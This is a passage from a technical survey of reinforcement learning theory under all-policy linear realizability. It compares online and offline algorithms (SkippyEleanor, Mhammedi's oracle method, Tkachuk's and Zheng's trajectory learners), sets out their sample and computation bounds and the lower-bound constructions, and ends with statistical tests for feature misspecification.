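For $d=10$ and $LB=10^{10}$, at most about 1,250 failures can occur at one step. Squaring $LB$ to $10^{20}$ raises the limit only to about 2,400. In general, up to logarithmic factors, the per-step limit $N$ is of order $d$, and the whole run has at most order $dH$ failures.

### The guarantee

When the check passes, the predicted value of the start state cannot be far above the current policy's value. The prediction at the $k$-th unskipped state covers the rewards until the next unskipped state plus an estimated value there. The episodes for $k+1$ test that estimate by following the same policy up to that next state and then taking the greedy action there. Weisz and colleagues combine these comparisons by induction, starting from $k=H$, to show that when the algorithm ends, the predicted value exceeds the policy's value by at most $6\varepsilon$.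 Adding the $2\varepsilon$ from the optimism bound gives a total loss of at most $8\varepsilon$, so running the algorithm with $\varepsilon/8$ gives a loss of at most $\varepsilon$.

The number of interactions, without logarithms, is

$$\underbrace{H^3d^2}_{\text{rounds}}\times\underbrace{H}_{\text{policies per round}}\times\underbrace{\frac{d^5H^6}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{episodes per policy}}\times\underbrace{H}_{\text{steps}}=\frac{H^{11}d^7}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

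In most rounds, the check passes but the predictions are still uncertain. The number of these rounds is proportional to the squared confidence radius of the regression, which has to cover every possible guess at once. A guess contains on the order of $d^2H$ numbers, so the logarithm of the number of guesses on a fine grid is also of order $d^2H$. Targets can be as large as $H$, which contributes another factor of $H^2$. Only about $dH$ rounds are repeated after a failure, so they do not change the order of the total.

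For $d=H=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ and a maximum possible return of 10, the formula gives $10^{18}$ interactions. A simulator running a billion steps per second would need about 32 years, and the omitted factors would add to that. For the same values, the bound for Frozen Policy Iteration is a million episodes, but it holds only for deterministic transitions.

### Features that violate the assumption

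The guarantee tolerates a misspecification of order

$$\eta\lesssim\frac{\varepsilon^2}{d^6H^8}$$

up to logarithms. In the same modest case, with ten features and ten steps, this is $10^{-14}$. Numbers near 10 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic are about $1.8\times10^{-15}$ apart, so the features would have to be right almost to the limit of rounding error. Inserting the paper's own parameter sizes into its condition on $\eta$ gives $H^7$ instead of $H^8$, which would allow $10^{-13}$. With 100 features and 20 steps, the stated bound drops to about $4\times10^{-23}$.

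The proof requires these figures, but the algorithm might work with less accurate features. The check finds states that the learner should have skipped, and it attributes every discrepancy to such a state. It therefore does not test whether the features satisfy the assumption, and it cannot repair them if they don't.

A larger misspecification can therefore lead to false corrections. If the features fit the action values poorly, a large discrepancy may appear in a wide direction. The algorithm will still add that direction to $M$, and the smaller ellipsoid may then exclude the weights of real policies. The correct guess may no longer be available, and the predictions may stop being optimistic. If the algorithm uses all its permitted rounds without returning a policy, either the assumption is false or an event of small probability has occurred.

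Bad features can also go undetected. In the earlier process with states $s_1$ to $s_4$, deleting the second feature leaves every state-action pair with the single feature 1, and $\eta=0.5$. The actions in each state have identical features, so every guess assigns range zero to every state. The learner skips all states after the first and always goes left in $s_4$. All corrections are zero, so the predicted and observed corrections agree, and the algorithm returns a policy worth 1. The optimal policy, which goes right in $s_4$, is worth 2.

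### The search over guesses

SkippyEleanor is computationally inefficient because of the maximization at the start of each round. For $d=H=10$, a guess has 50 vectors of ten numbers at each of nine steps, or 4,500 numbers, which the learner must choose together with 100 weights. Trying ten values for each number in the guess would give $10^{4500}$ possible guesses. The sample count stays polynomial because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of guesses, but an exhaustive search has to go through all of them.

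Nobody has found an efficient way to search for the guess. The guess determines the skipping probabilities, whose products appear in the regression targets, so the predicted value depends on the guess in a highly nonlinear way. Weisz and colleagues looked for efficient approximations whose errors add up over the steps, but the errors of those they could derive multiply instead, growing exponentially with $H$. They suggest building on the bonus-based algorithm for linear MDPs instead of ELEANOR. That would make the choice of weights efficient, but the learner would still have to find the guess.

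### A classification oracle

Mhammedi's algorithm in *Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions* handles random transitions and finds a near-optimal policy with a polynomial number of episodes. It passes the hard computation to a cost-sensitive classification subroutine, which it calls a polynomial number of times.

An oracle, in this context, is a subroutine that the analysis assumes to be available. *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (2018) defines the one for cost-sensitive classification as follows. The input is a list of observations $x_i$, each with a cost $c_i(a)$ for every action. The output is a policy from a given class $\Pi$ whose average cost is within a chosen tolerance of

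$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_i(\pi(x_i)).$$

If the cost of an action is minus its estimated value, the oracle returns the policy with the highest average estimated value on the recorded states.

Suppose each state has one number $x$, and a policy with weight $\theta$ goes right if $\theta x>0$ and left otherwise. In one state $x=1$ and going left costs 3. In another $x=2$ and going right costs 1. The other choices cost 0. A positive weight sends the learner right in both states, for an average cost of 0.5, while a negative weight sends it left in both, for an average of 1.5. No weight avoids both costs, so the oracle returns a positive one, which has the lower average. Unlike ordinary classification, this problem weights mistakes by their cost.

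Unlike in the earlier search, the size of the hard problem does not have to grow with the number of steps. Mhammedi describes the earlier methods as solving non-convex problems whose number of variables grows with the horizon, which can take time exponential in the horizon. His oracle can be implemented efficiently whenever the number of features is constant.

A simple case shows why a small number of features helps. Take policies that choose between two actions by the sign of a linear score. Each recorded state divides the space of weights into two halves, one for each action. With $n$ states, the resulting regions number at most

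$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i},$$

and all weights in a region make the same choices on the data. A program can compute the cost of one weight vector per region and keep the best. For 1,000 states there are about a million regions with three features, but about $5\times10^{21}$ with ten. The number is polynomial in $n$ for any fixed $d$ and grows very quickly with $d$.

Ke and colleagues point out that the oracle may be NP-hard to implement for a general number of features. With two actions and equal costs for all mistakes, the oracle must find the linear classifier with the fewest errors, which is known to be NP-hard. A programmer could train an ordinary classifier in place of the oracle, but the guarantee would then hold only if that classifier came close to the minimum cost every time the algorithm called it.

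### Where efficient online learning stands

The table lists the online algorithms for all-policy realizability. The episode counts omit constants and logarithms, and $C^*$ compares the optimal policy with a given reference policy.

| Algorithm | Transitions | Episodes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkippyEleanor (2023) | random | $d^7H^{10}/\varepsilon^2$ | joint search with no known efficient method |
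| Mhammedi's algorithm (2025) | random | polynomial | efficient with a classification oracle |
| Frozen Policy Iteration (2026) | deterministic | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | efficient |
| Extension by Xia and colleagues (2026) | random | $d^2H^7C^*/\varepsilon^3$ | efficient with a good reference policy |

No known algorithm, including those from 2026, handles random transitions in polynomial time without an oracle, a simulator or a reference policy.

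Nobody has proved that the general problem is hard, either. The hardness result of Karimi and Tan does not apply, because it assumes linear values only for some policies. Weisz and colleagues suggest that a reduction from satisfiability might work, but there is an obstacle to the usual kind, which would turn a formula into a decision process that a computer can simulate while the learner interacts with it. The same computer could also save and restore states, and with that access the planner of Yin and colleagues runs in polynomial time. The reduction would then give an efficient randomized algorithm for satisfiability. A hardness proof would more plausibly start from a problem that supplies random samples that the computer can pass to the learner once but cannot redraw from the same state.

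Learning under Bellman completeness has a similar gap between sample efficiency and computational efficiency. FRANCIS, an algorithm by Zanette and colleagues, is efficient if, for each feature direction, some policy can reach it well enough. Golowich and Moitra's method for small action sets replaces the usual exploration bonuses, which are quadratic in the features, with bonuses that preserve linearity.

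For deterministic transitions, Mhammedi and colleagues maintain a subspace of feature directions for each step of the episode. They test whether new trajectories produce feature vectors outside it and, if so, add a direction, which can happen at most $d$ times. They also show that after $n$ independent samples from any distribution, the next one lies outside the span of the first $n$ with probability at most $d/(n+1)$. For $d=10$ and $n=999$, this is 1%. They need no assumption about how rare directions are, because directions missing from the samples are also unlikely to matter later.

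## Learning from recorded trajectories

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot test a skipping rule on new episodes, as SkippyEleanor does, or run its latest policy to measure the return. Under all-policy linear realizability, what it can learn depends on whether the dataset contains full trajectories or only separate transitions.

### Why separate transitions are not enough

When the data consist of separate transitions, good features and good coverage are not enough. Foster and colleagues construct processes with $S$ states and three steps per episode in which concentrability is at most 16 and two features fit the values of every policy. Every learner still needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ transitions. Since $S$ can be arbitrarily large, no sample bound in terms of $d$, $H$ and $C$ alone is possible.

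In the start state, action 1 leads to a state $W$ with a known reward of $3/8$. Action 2 leads to one of a huge number of middle states, each either planted or unplanted. A planted state leads to $X$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to $Y$. An unplanted state leads to $Z$ with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to $Y$. The rewards are 1 in $X$, 0 in $Y$ and $\alpha/\beta$ in $Z$, so every middle state has the value $\alpha$. Action 2 always leads to a planted state, so no policy can reach an unplanted state or $Z$. The learner has to distinguish two versions of this process.

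| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $\alpha$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $\beta$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in $Z$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 2 at the start | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a random middle state leads to $X$, $Y$, $Z$ | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

Action 1 is better in version A and action 2 in version B, and choosing the wrong one loses $1/8$. Only the first action matters, so all policies have the same action values. If the two features of a state-action pair are its values in A and in B, the weights $(1,0)$ fit version A exactly and $(0,1)$ fit version B.

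The data cover the start state, all middle states equally, and $W$, $X$ and $Y$. They leave out $Z$, which concentrability permits because no policy reaches it, so the learner never sees the one reward that differs between the versions. Transitions out of a random middle state also have the same distribution in both versions, as the last row of the table shows. A learner can therefore tell the versions apart only if it sees the same middle state at least twice. A state that once led to $X$ must be planted, and its next transition leads to $X$ with probability $1/4$ in version A and $1/2$ in version B. Such repeats are rare when there are many middle states. With $10^{12}$ of them, the proof covers datasets of up to 500 transitions, and the expected loss is then at least $1/32$ in one of the processes.

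Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage. If the data contained only the middle states that a policy can reach, a learner could estimate $\alpha$ directly from the share of transitions to $X$. The unreachable states add transitions of another kind that obscure this share, so data that cover more of the process are less useful here. An online learner can instead take action 2 about a hundred times and average the rewards, which is enough to distinguish $1/4$ from $1/2$ with 95% confidence.

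Either of two stronger assumptions would rule out the example. The first is Bellman completeness, which fails because in version B the backup of the version-A values is $1/2$ in planted states and $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$ in unplanted ones, although all middle states have the same features. The second is Xie and Jiang's stricter form of coverage, which compares the data with the next-state distribution of every state-action pair, including unreachable ones. The data would then have to include $Z$, whose reward would identify the version.

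Unreachable states are not essential to the argument. Foster and colleagues also give a construction in which the data are a mixture of distributions that policies really produce. It stacks $L$ layers of middle states, and the unplanted states of one layer lead to the planted states of the next. Only the last layer leads to $Z$, so every policy reaches $Z$ with probability of order $2^{-L}$ at most, and the data almost never show its reward. Any learner then needs on the order of

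$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}$$

transitions. Both constructions need random transitions. When transitions are deterministic, concentrability and a realizable $q^*$ are enough, by an earlier result of Chen and Jiang.

### What complete trajectories add

In the three-step example, complete trajectories make the problem easy. A behavior policy that tosses a coin at the start takes action 2 in half the episodes, and the final reward in each of those episodes is a direct sample of that action's value. About 200 trajectories can therefore replace the hundred online episodes.

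The middle states have range zero, so a regression target should skip them. Separate transitions do not allow this, because one record shows that action 2 led to a certain middle state and other records show where other middle states led, but these can't be linked unless the same state happens to appear in both. A trajectory records both steps in sequence, so the target can skip the middle state.

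A stopped-return target multiplies the skipping probabilities of successive states and adds up the rewards between them, so it depends on the joint distribution of an episode's states, not just the distribution at each step. With complete trajectories, the learner can compute this target for any skipping rule from the same data. Under the correct rule, the target's mean is linear for any value estimate. The learner doesn't need to recognize the states, because their features determine the skipping probabilities.

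All trajectories must come from a single behavior policy, because the proof of linearity starts from that policy's mean return, and the mean return of a mixture of policies can be nonlinear. Tkachuk et al. (2024) note that a single policy with good coverage may not exist, which would make a mixture necessary, and that their result does not immediately extend to mixtures.

Concentrability is also a demanding assumption. Suppose transitions are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state. For each pair reachable at a given step, some policy reaches it with certainty. The probabilities of these pairs in the data add up to at most 1, so $C$ is at least the number of pairs reachable at that step. $C$ can then be small only if few pairs are reachable at each step, and a table could handle such a process. The results below therefore matter mainly for processes in which randomness spreads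 every policy over many states.

### Searching over skipping rules

The learner in the 2024 paper does not know the correct rule, so it considers all of them. A guess has the same form as in online learning, a few weight vectors per step that determine every state's skipping probability. For each guess, the learner works backward from the last step and builds a set of plausible weight vectors at each step:

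1. It forms stopped-return targets with every combination of plausible weights from the later steps, and fits each version by least squares.
2. It enlarges the resulting set of fits by adding all weight vectors within a fixed distance of one of them, to allow for noise.
3. At every recorded pair, it computes the gap between the largest and smallest predictions in the set, after clipping them to the range from 0 to $H$. If the average gap exceeds a threshold, it rejects the guess.

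Among the guesses that survive at every step, the learner picks the one with the highest predicted value of the start state and returns the greedy policy for that guess's weights.

Every guess, right or wrong, defines a best policy among those that follow the behavior policy $b$ in skipped states. With high probability, the sets contain this policy's true weights. This is because, if the later sets contain its later weights, one of the targets in step 1 uses exactly those weights. The mean of that target is the policy's action-value function, which is linear by assumption. If the guess is wrong, however, other weights in the sets can produce nonlinear targets and fits that lie far apart. The correct guess makes all the targets linear, so the sets stay small.

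A process with no rewards shows how the check works. It has ten steps with one state each. Each state has two actions, with features 1 and 2, that lead to the same next state. All action values are zero, so the weight 0 is correct for every policy. Suppose the behavior policy takes the first action 90% of the time, which gives $C=10$, and step 2 of the procedure adds all weights within 0.01 of a fit.

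The correct rule skips every state after the first. Each target is then a full return of 0, and the plausible weights lie between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ at every step. Now take a guess that skips nothing. If the largest plausible weight at some step is $w$, the larger of the two predictions there is $2w$, and this becomes the target for both actions one step earlier. The least-squares fit is

$$2w\cdot\frac{0.9\times1+0.1\times2}{0.9\times1+0.1\times4}\approx1.69\,w .$$

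Multiplying by 1.69 and adding 0.01 at each step gives a largest weight of 2.77 at step 1, so the predicted start value is about 5.5, even though the process has no rewards. Without the check, a learner that chose the highest start value would choose this guess or a similar one. The check prevents this because the guess has an average gap of about 3.0 at step 1, compared with 0.01 for the correct rule.

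A rule that makes the opposite mistake, skipping too many states, passes the check but has a lower start value. In the earlier process with states $s_1$ to $s_4$ and coin-tossing data, a rule that skips $s_4$ produces accurate estimates for a policy that tosses a coin at $s_4$. That policy has a start value of 1.5. The correct rule does not skip $s_4$ and gives a start value of 2, so the learner selects it.

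The final policy's loss has three possible sources. First, even the correct rule loses some value by skipping, at most about $2H\alpha$ for this paper's choice of thresholds. Second, choosing the candidate with the highest start value adds no loss, because the correct rule is among the candidates. Third, the predictions may exceed the greedy policy's actual value. The check bounds the average gap only on the recorded data, so concentrability is needed to extend the bound to the states that the new policy visits, which increases the bound by a factor of $C$.

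The 2024 paper arrives at a sample size of order $C^4H^7d^4/\epsilon^2$ for a loss of at most $\epsilon$, up to logarithms. A later paper on policy evaluation, which appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, tightens one of the lemmas. In that published version, Tkachuk and colleagues show that the same learner needs only

$$\frac{C^3H^7d^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories, a factor of $Cd$ fewer. For $d=H=10$, $C=4$ and $\epsilon=1$, the order falls from $2.6\times10^{13}$ to $6.4\times10^{11}$.

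Like SkippyEleanor, this learner has no known efficient implementation, because it has to search over guesses. The 2024 guarantee also allows misspecification only up to order $\epsilon^2/(C^2H^5d^2)$, which is about $6\times10^{-9}$ for the same values.

### Evaluating a given policy

If the task is to estimate the value of a given policy $\pi$, the highest start value is no longer a good criterion, because $\pi$ may be bad. The 2026 evaluation method uses the same kind of search but averages the estimate in each target over the actions of $\pi$. Each surviving guess gives a good estimate for a mixed policy that follows $b$ in skipped states and $\pi$ elsewhere. The learner must find a guess whose mixed policy has nearly the same value as $\pi$.

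The two values differ only because of the skipped states, and the learner can estimate the advantage of $\pi$ over $b$ there from its own fitted values $\hat q$. It selects the guess that minimizes

$$\max_h\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\omega(s_h^j)\,\Big|\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s_h^j)-b(a\mid s_h^j)\big)\,\hat q(s_h^j,a)\Big| ,$$

where $s_h^j$ is the state at step $h$ of trajectory $j$. For the correct guess, this is at most $\alpha$ plus estimation error, since the rule skips only states where the choice of action hardly matters.

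The process with states $s_1$ to $s_4$ again shows the difference between the two criteria. The data come from the coin-tossing policy, and the table gives the estimates without sampling noise.

| Skipped states | Estimated advantage in $s_4$ | Start value, always right | Start value, always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_2$, $s_3$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $s_2$, $s_3$, $s_4$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Selecting the row with the smallest advantage gives the first row for both policies, and both values in that row are correct. Selecting the row with the highest start value would give the second row for the policy that always goes left and overstate that policy's value by 0.5.

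The criterion contains the action probabilities $b(a\mid s)$, which is why the method requires a known behavior policy, as Tkachuk and colleagues state in their abstract. Optimization from the same data does not. Importance weighting also needs these probabilities, but the variance of its weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the new method needs

$$\frac{C^5H^7d^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

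trajectories up to logarithms. The two additional factors of $C$, compared with optimization, arise because the learner measures the advantage on the recorded states but needs it to be small in the states that $\pi$ visits. The error bound gains one factor of $C$, and the sample size gains its square. For $d=H=10$, $C=4$ and $\epsilon=1$, the order is $10^{13}$. The search over guesses again has no known efficient implementation.

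### Making each target the value of one policy

For policy optimization, Zheng removes the search. The algorithm goes backward through the episode once and solves one convex regression per step. It derives the skipping rule from its own fits instead of guessing it, and it chooses the substituted values so that the next target is exactly the action-value function of some policy. That target is linear by assumption, so no bound on ranges over all policies is needed.

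The algorithm sets aside some trajectories as reference data. From their feature vectors it computes an uncertainty $W(s)$ for each state, large if some action's features are rare in the data. It then starts at the last step and does the following at each one:

1. It computes the stopped-return target of every trajectory in a fresh batch. The later steps already have their skipping rule and substituted values.
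2. It fits a linear function $\hat q$ to these targets.
3. It compares the largest and smallest predictions in each state. If they differ by at least $2W(s)$, the state is a stopping point with the value

$$v(s)=\max_a\hat q(s,a)-W(s).$$

Otherwise, later targets skip the state and continue along the recorded trajectory.

The final policy takes the action with the highest prediction at every step.

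The value $v(s)$ is pessimistic, since it lies below the largest prediction by the full uncertainty. Let $q$ be the true action values in the state, given what happens later, and suppose that every prediction is within $W$ of the truth. The true value of the action with the highest prediction is then at least $v$, so $v\le\max_a q$. Since the predictions differ by at least $2W$, we also have

$$v=\max_a\hat q-W\ \ge\ \min_a\hat q+W\ \ge\ \min_a q .$$

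So $v$ lies between the lowest and highest true values. A policy that randomizes between the worst and best actions with the right probabilities therefore has value exactly $v$.

Suppose a state has two actions with predicted values 1.8 and 1.0, and $W=0.3$. The predictions differ by 0.8, which exceeds $2W=0.6$, so the algorithm stops there with $v=1.5$. Whatever the true values are, if each is within 0.3 of its prediction, some mixture of the two actions has value 1.5.

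| True value, better action | True value, worse action | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | $0.3/0.4=0.75$ |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | $0.2/0.2=1$ |
| 2.1 | 0.7 | $0.8/1.4\approx0.57$ |

If the predictions were 1.8 and 1.4 instead, the true values could be 1.9 and 1.6. Both exceed 1.5, so no mixture would have a value of exactly 1.5. But the predictions differ by 0.4, which is less than 0.6, so the algorithm skips the state.

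These mixtures define a single policy, which Zheng calls the witness. It follows the behavior policy in skipped states and uses the appropriate mixture at stopping points. The learner never computes the witness and could not do so, because the probabilities depend on the true values. The proof needs only its existence, and it proceeds by induction from the last step:

- At the last step the target is the reward, so its mean is linear and the fit is accurate to within $W$.
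- The accurate fit guarantees that a suitable mixture exists in every stopping state of that step. This fixes the witness there.
- One step earlier, a target follows the recorded actions through skipped states, exactly as the witness would. When it stops, it substitutes $v$, which is exactly what the witness earns from that state. The mean of the target is therefore the witness's action value.
- The witness is a policy, so this function is linear. The new fit is again accurate to within $W$, and the argument repeats.

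Extending the witness to an earlier step does not change its later actions, so the targets that the algorithm has already used stay valid.

In the process with states $s_1$ to $s_4$, suppose the fit at step 3 predicts 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right, with $W=0.2$. The algorithm stops in $s_4$ with the value 0.7. The true values of left and right are 0 and 1, so the witness goes right with probability 0.7. At step 2, the targets are $0+0.7$ from $s_2$ and $1+0.7$ from $s_3$, which the weights $(0.7,\,1)$ fit exactly. In each of these states, both actions have the same features and therefore the same prediction, so the algorithm skips both states. At step 1, the targets are $1+0+0.7$ for left and $0+1+0.7$ for right. Both equal 1.7, as they must because the two actions have identical features.

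The error in the step-3 fit changed which policy was selected, but the later targets stayed linear because all-policy realizability makes every policy's values linear. In ordinary fitted Q-iteration, the value substituted into the target may not be the value of any policy. For example, a prediction of 1.1 for going right in $s_4$ exceeds what any policy can earn there, so all-policy realizability does not guarantee that a target containing it is linear.

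This is also why the algorithm needs no guess of the range. The earlier learners use the worst-case range over all policies, whereas Zheng's algorithm compares actions only under the witness's later behavior, for which the current fit already provides estimates.

### Loss, sample size and misspecification

The witness is nearly optimal. At a stopping point, its value is at most $2W$ below that of the best action. In a skipped state, the true values of the actions differ by less than $4W$. The greedy action is at most $2W$ worse than the best. If the average of $\min\{H,W\}$ is at most $a$ under every policy and at every step, the total loss is at most $6Ha$, with at most $4Ha$ from the witness and $2Ha$ from the greedy policy. With $H=10$, keeping this bound below 1 requires an average uncertainty of at most about 0.016. States with a large $W$ add little to the loss if every policy visits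 them rarely, which makes concentrability relevant here.

Regression on bounded targets controls the error of clipped predictions, but the interval argument concerns unclipped ones. For example, if the true value is 0, an unclipped prediction of $-50$ has no error after clipping. Zheng therefore restricts each regression to weights whose predictions on the reference pairs stay almost within the possible range of values. These constraints are linear, so the problem remains convex. They also keep the required sample size logarithmic in the bound $B$ on the weights, whereas a more direct argument would need a factor of $B^2$.

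The prescribed batch sizes give a total sample size of order $CH^7d^2/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve the exponent of $\epsilon$. The table compares the three learners.

| Method | Task | Trajectories | Behavior policy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, highest start value | optimization | $C^3H^7d^3/\epsilon^2$ | may be unknown | no efficient method known |
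| Search, smallest advantage | evaluation | $C^5H^7d^3/\epsilon^2$ | must be known | no efficient method known |
| Backward pass with pessimistic values | optimization | $CH^7d^2/\epsilon^2$ | may be unknown | $H$ convex regressions |

"Efficient" here means polynomial, and the number of trajectories required can still be impractically large. For $d=H=B=10$, $C=4$, $\epsilon=1$ and 95% confidence, Zheng's explicit formulas give about $4\times10^{19}$ trajectories, because the constants and logarithms are large. The algorithm is simple enough to run with far less data, but then the guarantee does not apply.

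A variant tolerates features that are only approximately right. If the misspecification is at most a known $\eta$, the loss is at most

$$\tfrac34\epsilon+54H\sqrt{C_\varphi d}\;\eta .$$

The coverage constant $C_\varphi$ compares feature matrices instead of probabilities. It is the smallest number for which $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varphi\varphi^\top]\preceq C_\varphi\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\varphi\varphi^\top]$ holds for every policy at every step, and it never exceeds $C$. For $d=H=10$ and $C_\varphi=4$, the second term is about $3{,}400\,\eta$, so a misspecification of order $10^{-4}$ is acceptable when $\epsilon=1$. For similar values, the limit for the 2024 learner is only about $6\times10^{-9}$, because it has to represent the expected value of an arbitrary function, which multiplies the misfit by a factor of order $1/\alpha$. Zheng's target is the value of an actual policy, so its misfit is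 at most $\eta$.

The variant also shows how much the form of the data matters under feature coverage. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the smallest eigenvalue of the data's feature matrix is $1/d$, then $C_\varphi\le d$. Under this coverage condition, a learner given separate transitions can need exponentially many samples, but one given complete trajectories from a single policy needs only on the order of $C_\varphi H^3d(B^2+H^2d)/\epsilon^2$ trajectories.

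Zheng's method does not apply directly to policy evaluation. The learner cannot control the witness's mixing probabilities, so the witness's value can be far from the value of the policy being evaluated.

### When only one value function is linear

All three learners rely on every policy's values being linear. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) proves that if only the evaluated policy's values are linear, evaluation can require a number of trajectories exponential in $H$, even with two actions, a single behavior policy, and concentrability polynomial in $H$.

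They explain that a learner cannot distinguish states to which every candidate value function assigns the same values. In a large process, the same state rarely appears twice in the data, so the learner can do no better than merge such states and average their recorded transitions. Learning therefore depends on how well the data cover the merged process. In the example of Foster and colleagues, all middle states merge into one, which leads to $Z$ with probability $3/8$. A policy that takes action 2 then seems to reach $Z$ often, although the data contain nothing from $Z$. Concentrability is therefore infinite in the merged process, although it is at most 16 in the original one.

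Concentrability in the merged process bounds the worst-case number of samples from above and below. Jia and colleagues construct an example where this concentrability is $2^{\Omega(H)}$, although the original process's concentrability is only of order $H^3$ and the data at each step follow the distribution of one behavior policy. A general reduction converts any such hard example into one that stays hard when the learner sees complete trajectories.

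This is consistent with the polynomial bound for evaluation under all-policy realizability. When only $q^\pi$ is linear, states that merge may differ greatly for other policies, and the features need not reflect the difference. If all policies have linear values, however, the probability of reaching a state where actions matter must be linear in the features, and the learner can skip the other states.

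For optimization, the corresponding weak assumption is that only $q^*$ is linear. The 2026 paper by Tkachuk and colleagues lists this case as impossible with trajectory data and concentrability, and cites Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. Their theorem does give a lower bound for trajectories, of order

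$$\frac{1}{\epsilon\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}\min\Big\{2^H,\ \sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best actions. But the theorem assumes only that the data cover the optimal policy.

The basic version of the construction, for separate transitions, depends on actions missing from the data. Two first actions have average rewards of $1/2$ and $1/2+\Delta$. The better one leads, through a large group of intermediate states, to a final state where the recorded action has reward 1. The other leads to a final state where the recorded action has reward 0. Two further actions are available there but never appear in the data, one with reward 1 and the other with reward $-2$. The optimal value is 1 in both final states, so $q^*$ does not show which state is safe, and a learner that ends up in the wrong one cannot tell which untried action to take. All-policy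 concentrability would require the data to include those actions, and the learner could then tell which one to take.

The exponential lower bound that Jia and colleagues prove for policy evaluation also implies one for policy optimization, even when $q^*$ is linear. In one of their hard processes, subtracting a large known penalty from the reward of every action that the evaluated policy would not take makes that policy optimal, and adding one feature that marks the penalized actions makes $q^*$ linear. If the learner must first choose between accepting a known reward and entering the process, then choosing well for different known rewards amounts to estimating the policy's value, so the evaluation bound applies.

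This argument has the same limitation, because Jia and colleagues define concentrability only for the evaluated policy. Neither theorem, as stated, covers data that satisfy the all-policy condition $C$. The two papers therefore leave open whether trajectories with that coverage suffice when only $q^*$ is linear.

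## Measuring misspecification in data and repairing the features

The guarantees so far treat η as given. In practice, we have to use data to find out whether the features fit well enough, and decide what to do if they don't.

### Separating noise from lack of fit

The most direct test needs a simulator that can return to the same state-action pair. Choose $k$ pairs and run the policy $\pi$ from each of them $m$ times. Let $y_{ij}$ be the $j$th return from pair $i$, $\bar y_i$ the average return of that pair, and $\hat f_i$ the prediction of the least-squares fit. The squared residuals split exactly into two sums:

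$$\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\hat f_i)^2=m\sum_i(\bar y_i-\hat f_i)^2+\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2 .$$

The last sum compares returns from the same pair with each other, so it contains only noise, whatever the features are. The sum before it contains the lack of fit, plus whatever noise the averages still carry. The classical lack-of-fit test compares the two per degree of freedom:

$$F=\frac{m\sum_i(\bar y_i-\hat f_i)^2/(k-d)}{\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2/(k(m-1))}.$$

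If $q^\pi$ is linear on these pairs and the noise variance is constant, both parts estimate that variance and $F$ is close to 1. A misfit raises only the numerator. (The variance of returns usually differs between pairs, in which case each pair needs its own variance estimate.)

Suppose the returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the fit is off by 0.1 at some pair. The average of $m$ rollouts has a standard error of $1/\sqrt m$, so after 100 rollouts the misfit equals one standard error. Noise alone produces a deviation at least that large about a third of the time. The misfit equals two standard errors after 400 rollouts and three after 900.

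Pooling many pairs helps if the misfit is widespread. With 50 pairs, 10 features, 100 rollouts per pair and a root-mean-square misfit of 0.1, the numerator averages $1+100\times0.5/40=2.25$. If the mean is linear and the noise is normal, $F$ exceeds 1.4 only 5% of the time. A test with that threshold would detect this misfit in about 98% of cases. If only one of the 50 pairs is off by 0.1, the numerator averages about 1.03 and the test will almost certainly miss it. Checking the largest residual instead requires a threshold of about 3.3 standard errors, to allow for 50 comparisons, so a 50% chance of detecting that pair takes about 1,100 rollouts per pair.

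In principle, two rollouts per pair are enough. Jiang and Xie note that for two independent targets $y$ and $y'$ from the same pair, and a fixed prediction $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)(y'-f)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(q^\pi-f)^2\big],$$

because the two noise terms average to zero when multiplied. But each product has a standard deviation of about 1 in the example and a mean of only 0.01, so reaching two standard errors takes 40,000 pairs. The design with 100 rollouts from each of 50 pairs estimates the same kind of average to within about 0.002 from only 5,000 rollouts, though it covers far fewer pairs.

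Each such test checks only one policy, so a failed test can refute all-policy linear realizability, but passed tests cannot confirm it. In the process with two corridors, for example, the policy that always chooses 0 and the policy that always chooses 1 would both pass, although other policies have nonlinear values.

### What the data leave undetermined

With one rollout per state-action pair, we can't separate misspecification from noise in the returns without further assumptions. For example, in one process, $q^\pi$ is exactly linear and each return is 1 above or below it with equal probability. In another, returns have no noise, but the true value of each pair is 1 above or below the same linear function, in an irregular pattern. If no pair occurs twice, the two datasets look the same, although $\eta$ is 0 in the first process and about 1 in the second. Running a second rollout from each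 pair would distinguish them, because the two returns would always match in the second process but not in the first.

Several assumptions can replace the second rollout. If the noise variance is known, any mean squared residual above that variance is misfit. If values change smoothly between similar pairs, those pairs can serve as approximate repeats.

A richer regression can also give a lower bound on the linear fit's misfit. Noise in the returns adds equally to every model's expected held-out error, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from another. If a linear fit has a held-out mean squared error of 1.30 and a neural network has 1.21, the linear fit's mean squared misfit is at least 0.09, apart from sampling error. If the network's error is no lower, the linear fit's misfit may be small, or both models may fit poorly.

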